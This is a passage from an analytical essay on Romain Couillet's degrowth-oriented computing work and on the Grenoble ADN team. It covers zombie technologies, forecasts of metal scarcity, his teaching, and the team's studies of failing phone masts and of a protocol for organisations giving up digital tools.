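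Couillet has no documented joint paper, talk or course with Halloy or Monnin. He is connected to Halloy by a shared idea and to Monnin by a framework that Couillet and his co-authors cite and use.

Monnin is also less hostile to machines than Couillet is in his recent columns. In his 2016 slides, *Transition numérique et effondrement écologique*, Monnin called technophiles and technophobes two sides of the same coin. He argued that closing off an unsustainable future requires a good understanding of technology, and he supported a simpler web that people could afford to run during a transition. Couillet, whose style of politics is different, advises kicking hospital robots.

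### Is all high technology zombie?

Halloy told Monnin that most technical systems from the industrial revolution, and most of their successors, are zombies, whether digital or not. Others make similarly broad claims. In a position paper, Waag (2025), a Dutch institute for technology and society, says that all computing is extractive by default and that no technology is completely green. The announcement of an EPFL talk, *Victor Petit In discussion with Sophie Dars and Carlo Menon* (2024), applies "zombie" to any building designed on currently dominant principles. These claims may be true, but if "zombie" covers nearly everything, the term cannot help a town decide what to close first.

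The idea of zombie technologies would be more useful if people treated it as a matter of degree. For example, if a country keeps a constant number of phones in use, the new metal it needs each year, as a share of all the metal in its phones, is the fraction it fails to recycle divided by the phones' lifetime in years. If it recycles 22% of the metal and phones last three years, it needs 26% a year. If it recycles 90% and phones last ten years, it needs 1%, which cuts mining for phones by a factor of 26.

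This would not satisfy Halloy, because at 1% a year the country would still mine ten times the metal in its phones over a thousand years. He adds that industrial recycling often yields lower-quality materials, and that with the same materials and processes it could even make matters worse. But how much that much mining matters depends on the metal. Silicon and aluminium make up over a third of the Earth's crust by weight, so the amount is trivial for them, but it may not be for indium.

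A drawback of making equipment last longer is that production can become uneven. In *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025) calculated how production changes once a society has all the equipment it wants and industry only replaces what wears out. If the equipment was deployed quickly compared with its lifetime, much of it wears out at around the same time, so production rises and falls. Doubling the life of phones would therefore halve average production, but it could also leave factories idle for years between busy periods, and someone would have to pay to keep the factories and their skilled workers.

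Reuse avoids some of this. In *ICT Within Limits Is Bound To Be Old-Fashioned By Design*, Michel and Frenkiel (2025) propose running university computing entirely on discarded electronics. They call digital infrastructures dead technologies and negative commons, but accept a duty to maintain them until people can do without them. Their plan uses discarded devices, which are zombies in Nova's sense, to maintain digital infrastructures, which are zombies in Halloy's. It suits a university surrounded by organisations that buy new computers, but if they all copied it, usable waste would eventually run out.

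### Does scarcity doom the digital sector?

Girard and colleagues write that studies suggest the digital sector is doomed in the long term. They blame the destruction of the ecosystems it needs, the complexity of its supply chains, the social instability it creates, and limited supplies of minerals and energy.

Forecasts of metals running out have a poor record. In slides from 2016, Monnin predicted that silver, lead, zinc and gold would run out between 2020 and 2050, and all metals before 2100. Much of that period is still to come, but the method is flawed because reserves include only the deposits that companies know about and can mine at a profit, so exploration and higher prices add to them. The US Geological Survey put world gold reserves at 57,000 tonnes in 2017 and 64,000 in 2025, although miners had extracted about 25,000 tonnes in between.

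Phone makers could also outbid most other buyers of gold. A phone contains about 0.03 grams, which costs about $4 at $130 a gram. A tenfold price rise would add $35 to the cost of the phone, and it would affect jewellers first.

The slides were also too pessimistic about energy. They listed solar power's return as at most 2.5 units of energy per unit invested, when a rich society supposedly needs 12 to 14. A modern panel generates as much energy as it took to make within about two years and lasts 25 or more, so its return is at least 12 before counting storage and the grid.

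Halloy told Monnin that these technologies will disappear either because of physical limits or because societies must give them up to survive. The second reason is a better reply than depletion because it is based on the harm they do, and would hold even if gold lasted for centuries. It also makes renunciation a real choice, since people could only debate the timing if phones were going to vanish anyway.

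Supply chains could fail long before mines run out of ore, because so few factories make the most advanced chips that a war or an embargo could stop production. Hospitals and town halls therefore have a good reason to keep spare parts and a way of working on paper, whether or not anyone ever closes a chip factory on purpose.

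## What do he and his colleagues in Grenoble teach and study?

Couillet teaches low-tech to master's students in computing, while colleagues in Grenoble study how town halls, farms and phone networks might manage with less digital technology. Sophie Quinton, a computer scientist at Inria, leads the main team doing this research, and Couillet does not appear to be a member. His best-documented contribution is a method, published with three co-authors in July 2025, for helping an organisation give up some of its digital tools.

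### In the classroom

His low-tech course is called "Embodying the shift: digital in the age of low-tech". According to Université Grenoble Alpes' *UE Embodying the shift*, a catalogue page from September 2023, he runs it in English each spring for first-year master's students, with 15 hours of lectures and 18 of practical work. It earns 3 of the year's 60 credits. In *Éléphants numériques et tours d’ivoire*, Couillet wrote in early 2026 that he taught digital de-escalation (reducing a society's reliance on computing) for 36 hours to 30 students, and that all of them strongly approved. This is probably a slightly longer version of the same course.

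Most of his other teaching is conventional. *Courses*, an undated list on his website, includes random matrices (since 2014), optimisation (since 2018), and supervised learning, algorithms and fairness in machine learning (all since 2020). The low-tech course is missing, so the list is probably out of date and he may have dropped some of the others. He also lists a first-year course in the programming language OCaml. In the essay *Carnage Exams*, he asks why students spend six hours a week for twelve weeks on something so useless. That makes 72 hours, twice what he has for low-tech. OCaml does have uses, but he is unlikely to be persuaded by its best-known commercial user, the trading firm Jane Street.

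He now begins every course by asking the students why they are learning computer science. Most don't know, and some have told him they go to class in order to go to class. He warns them that he is about to put a weapon in their hands. Knowing how computers work will help them avoid ending up on the margins of society, but companies will also hire them to use it for purposes they did not choose. He writes of "our collective cowardice" in continuing to train people for an industry that he thinks is speeding up a planetary disaster.

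Couillet has also taught scientific communication to doctoral students at a Grenoble engineering doctoral school since 2012. In *Le cancer de l’intelligence artificielle*, he says he wants them to tell a sincere story about their research that covers who they are, why they chose the subject, what they doubt and what they are sure of. He thinks the usual conference talk is a rather violent ritual, in which senior researchers ask a beginner questions they can already answer. The two students who told him about their unwanted drone and AI projects both took this course. Their stories are weak evidence about doctoral students in general, because the course asks students to discuss their doubts.

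His work outside his own courses has met more resistance. In late 2025 he advertised a master's internship called "deeds, not words!", after the suffragettes' slogan, on practical ways to oppose the "technomonde". The intern would study the history of struggles against technology and relate it to current events such as burnt 5G masts, cyberattacks and local action against the microelectronics industry. Seven students applied. By Couillet's account, the head of the computing faculty told him that this was not a computing subject and the end of digital technology was at least 500 or 1,000 years away.

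That forecast has no more support than Couillet's own. A better reason for the faculty to hesitate would have been that burning a mast is a crime, and an advertisement that promises practical means should make clear whether the intern will study such acts or learn from them.

In January 2026 the university president banned a conference that Couillet and others had organised on the links between Grenoble's computing laboratories and war. The ban arrived less than three hours before the start and cited a risk to public order. About thirty people met anyway, but Couillet stayed away because the ban named him three times. His colleagues seem less interested than his students. Only one of the 600 researchers who work in one building came to an afternoon discussion about screens and children that Couillet helped to set up outside it.

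### From random matrices to dismantling

Couillet's publications show how his research changed after 2021. In a list that runs to July 2023, he puts his mathematics under "Former Publications", though some of it is recent. For the 2022 meeting of GRETSI, the French signal processing conference, he lists six co-authored mathematical papers and three on ecological themes. One of these three, written with Achille Baucher, presents Pydynamo, a program for running models such as World3. For the 2023 meeting he lists two papers on digital technology, one about its social effects and one, written with G. Poissonnier, about why and how to dismantle it.

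Valentin Girard, who became Couillet's main co-author on the subject, wrote the paper on social effects with six others. He is writing a thesis on digital technology in a post-growth society. He belongs to two laboratories, Couillet's LIG (computer science) and Maud Rio's G-SCOP (industrial design and production), so Couillet and Rio may well supervise him together. Quinton, however, counts the thesis among those of her own team.

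### The ADN team

Researchers in Grenoble had begun organising around these questions before Couillet took up his professorship in September 2021. Mandil, Allain and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropocène*, asked the university to fund research that does not rely on technological progress, "just in case" such progress falls short. The proposal came from two groups with about a hundred researchers in total. One of the groups had held a monthly seminar since April 2021. The groups wanted to know, among other things, how a society could depend less on digital technology while keeping its current knowledge. The proposal names nineteen researchers, including Rio but not Couillet.

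By 2025 Persyval, a Grenoble research programme in computing and mathematics, included the subject. Its *ICT-S* (2025) describes a research area, which Quinton and Rio coordinate, on degrowth, digital detachment and how to cope with recurring shortages of electronic components.

ADN, short for Anthropocène, Décroissance et Numérique, is the team that Quinton leads. She used to work on formal methods for real-time systems, which let engineers prove that, say, a braking controller always reacts in time. She changed direction in 2018, three years before Couillet. Quinton (2026), in *La science non faite de l’informatique dans l’Anthropocène*, a talk from March, bases the team's project on two premises:

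1. Economic growth is unlikely to separate from environmental damage.
2. A transition to a degrowth society that people would want to live in is possible.

She concludes that scientists have a moral responsibility to study degrowth as a strategy. The team aims to propose a new research programme for computing on that basis. On its website, ADN lists three lines of work: the place of digital technology in scenarios of the future, the political values in its design, and software and infrastructure as commons, including ways to "dedigitize".

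ADN became an official research team in 2026. Its entry in France's national register of research structures (RNSR), *ADN Anthropocène, Décroissance et Numérique*, lists Inria, the CNRS, Université Grenoble Alpes and Grenoble INP as its parent institutions from that year. The entry is also labelled "closed", probably because the team had not yet opened when the register last updated it in December 2025. Quinton was presenting the team's current work three months after that update.

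There is no evidence that Couillet founded or belongs to ADN. His tie to it is through Girard. He had no team in early 2026, when ADN was starting. In his biography, he still lists his team as POLARIS, which is very probably the team that excluded him.

### What if nobody replaced the phone masts?

Five doctoral students, including Girard, were working in ADN in March 2026. Nicolas Besson-Niebles is developing decision tools for farmers and others who share deliveries of local food, and Galaad Langlois studies how farming depends on digital infrastructure. Baptiste de Goër is looking at how computing courses could cover sustainability. Ludmila Courtillat--Piazza works on the resilience of mobile networks and asks what would happen if operators stopped replacing their base stations, the masts and equipment that connect phones to the network.

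Quinton calls this an unorthodox question with a classic method, stochastic geometry, which treats the positions of the masts as random points on a map and calculates how likely a phone is to be near enough to one of them. In the simplest version, if a share *u* of places has no signal when every mast works, that share becomes *u* to the power *s* when only a fraction *s* of the masts still work. If 1% of places have no signal at the start, 10% have none once half the masts have failed, and 32% have none once three quarters have failed. Coverage falls slowly at first, and many people might not notice for years.

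Mobile coverage could survive many more mast failures if operators cooperated. If four equal networks each left 1% of places without a signal, and every phone could use all four, three quarters of the masts could fail before that share rose back to 1%. Real operators often put their equipment on the same towers, so the gain would be smaller. Each remaining mast would also have to carry four times as much traffic, unless people used their phones less.

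Geometry cannot show whether they would, and Quinton says the modelling raises questions for sociology and the study of possible futures. The results could also interest people who have no sympathy for degrowth, such as an operator planning for a long embargo on parts.

### A protocol for giving up digital tools

Girard, Antoine Martin, Rio and Couillet developed a protocol to help organisations carry out ecological redirection. It is meant for companies, town halls, schools, clubs and almost any other group with a common purpose. Their example is an imaginary primary school, where the protocol would cover teaching, administration, contact with parents and canteen registration, but not what children do on screens at home. A group of at most 20 to 30 members, ideally drawn at random, makes the decisions.

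First, a researcher maps the organisation's attachments to its digital tools by watching people work, keeping a field journal and interviewing people in different roles. A larger number of people fill in a questionnaire of no more than 15 minutes about what each tool does, who uses it and how much they depend on it. The researcher looks for "locks" that keep a tool in place, such as an order from above, a lack of time or liking the tool, and for "levers" that would make it easier to drop. Habit can be either, because some people are used to doing without a tool.

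The results go into a graph with a dot for each tool. The vertical axis shows the tool's environmental impact, the horizontal axis shows how attached people are to it, and the colour shows how widely people use it. A dot at the top left represents a tool that does a lot of damage and that few people would miss, which makes it an easy candidate for closure.

The graph's usefulness depends on how well it measures impact. If better figures are hard to get, Girard and colleagues suggest using the amount of data a tool sends or stores, or the type of infrastructure it needs. The amount of data can be misleading, because making a laptop emits something like 250 kg of CO2, while running it for a year on French electricity emits about 2 kg. A school that gave up a video service but kept buying laptops every four years would look much better on the graph but pollute almost as much as before.

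Two workshops of two to three hours follow. In the first, the group hears the survey results and learns how the internet works, what harm digital technology does, how vulnerable a highly digital society is, and what people gain in the short term from using less. In the second, participants look at alternatives and write about a future in which their organisation uses less digital technology and they are happy about it. Girard and colleagues chose this exercise because when they included characters with a strong interest in keeping things as they were, participants proposed only minor changes. But real organisations have many such people, and a plan that hasn't been tested against their objections may be bolder but fail once they see it.

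The group then meets to debate, one function at a time, and tries to reach a consensus before resorting to a vote. The protocol sorts possible actions into four kinds, which in a school might look like this:

- **Prevent:** turn down an offer of a tablet for every pupil.
- **Renounce:** close the school's social media page.
- **De-digitise:** take canteen registrations on paper.
- **Substitute or add:** replace a parents' app with plain email.

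Attachment can also be a reason to keep a tool. Girard and colleagues give the example of an app that helps pupils with dyslexia. The pupils value it highly and its environmental impact is low, so giving it up would hurt them for very little benefit, and the group should look for reductions elsewhere. This is sensible, and much gentler than Couillet's call to close data centres. The example is an easy one, though. If the school had to buy tablets just to run the app, the group would have to weigh greater environmental harm against a child's reading. Under the protocol, it should then be cautious, look for satisfactory alternatives and consider social justice, but the group has to decide what those mean.

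A school may also have no control over its strongest attachments. If the education ministry requires a particular platform, pupils, parents and teachers have to use it even if they all agree to drop it. The most they can do is take a public position and press the ministry to change.

The last phase, closure, determines whether anything changes. Girard and colleagues offer no general method for it because each case is so different, and they recommend bringing in people with the right technical and organisational skills.

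### Two trials

When they published the protocol, Girard and colleagues were testing it in an eco-village run as a cooperative, whose members use few digital tools, and in a town hall, whose staff use many. In July 2025 both tests were still in the first phase, with the researchers analysing the survey material from the eco-village and collecting data at the town hall.

The researchers plan to use a questionnaire to find out how smoothly the process ran and where participants had trouble. They will measure what remains, such as devices, services and screen time, and ask again about attachments to judge whether digital practices changed. They will also use interviews and similar methods to look for social and technical barriers to change.

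These measures leave some gaps. Both decision-making groups consist of volunteers, who are likely to be keener than their colleagues, although a random sample is the protocol's preferred option. The published plan includes no comparison group for either trial. Digital use tends to grow by itself, so flat screen time at a town hall might be a success, but nobody could tell without a similar town hall that had not used the protocol. The plan also doesn't directly measure whether residents still get good service. If staff cut their screen time by making people queue for a form, that could count as progress. The researchers will supplement the figures with participants' stories, but they intend to use these to illustrate the benefits, so the stories are unlikely to reveal drawbacks.

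Girard and colleagues also acknowledge that the map will miss attachments people have not yet noticed, so the survey has to continue as the organisation changes. Because busy organisations offered only a few hours from a few people, the researchers think the current version is unlikely to redirect an organisation fully, and they describe it as a foot in the door. They also expect it to be hard to spread in an economy that still aims for growth.

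### Is it science or politics?

Taxpayers who favour growth might fairly ask why public institutions should fund a team that starts from the opposite view. Quinton answers with the idea of "undone science", which the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues described in 2010 as research that goes unfunded or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups think it worthwhile. Every research programme has limited time and money, so each choice of subject leaves others unexplored. She counts computing under degrowth among these unexplored subjects, along with smaller questions from colleagues, such as why programmers admire software that can easily grow but not software that can shrink.

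She also denies that ordinary research is neutral, citing a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Starting in the 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester and tougher tomatoes to withstand it. The machines cost over $50,000 each, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Lawyers for farmworkers and small farmers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that, if they won, it would have to stop all research with any potential practical use.

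The researchers never meant to drive out small farms, according to a study that Winner cites. Quinton faults them for not thinking about the consequences. She agrees with the philosopher Aurélien Berlan that researchers who assume their work is neutral mostly help to preserve the existing order.

Her argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that funding AI is neutral and funding degrowth is political. It is less effective at showing that degrowth deserves the money, since plenty of undone science is undone for good reason. ADN also has to pass the same test as the tomato researchers. A government could use a study of ageing phone masts to justify cutting off villages to save money, whatever the study's author intended.

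The "just in case" argument from Mandil and colleagues is a better defence of the team's work because it doesn't depend on ADN's premises. Someone who thinks there is only a one in five chance that growth will prove incompatible with a stable climate could still want a few people to work out what computing would look like if it did, and five theses are a small effort towards that. More cases like Britain's, with imports and materials included, should make the team less confident in ADN's first premise.

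Quinton distinguishes choosing a research question from the later work of building knowledge, reviewing it and spreading it. Values are hard to keep out of the choice, but they do more damage later if they start to decide the answer. The phone mast thesis seems fairly safe from this, because the geometry gives the same result whether or not the person calculating wants fewer phones. Quinton is also careful when she discusses videoconferencing. She notes that it saves some journeys but needs equipment and lets people live further from work, and she leaves open whether it is good for the environment. She warns against leaving decisions to experts alone, and advises colleagues to submit to peer review as far as possible.

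The protocol is more open to criticism because its first workshop is meant to motivate people to change. It presents the harms of digital technology and the benefits of using less before the group debates what to keep. Participants can vote as they like, but they have mostly heard one side. Girard and colleagues could easily fix this by giving half an hour to someone who relies on the tools and wants to keep them, such as the town hall's accountant.
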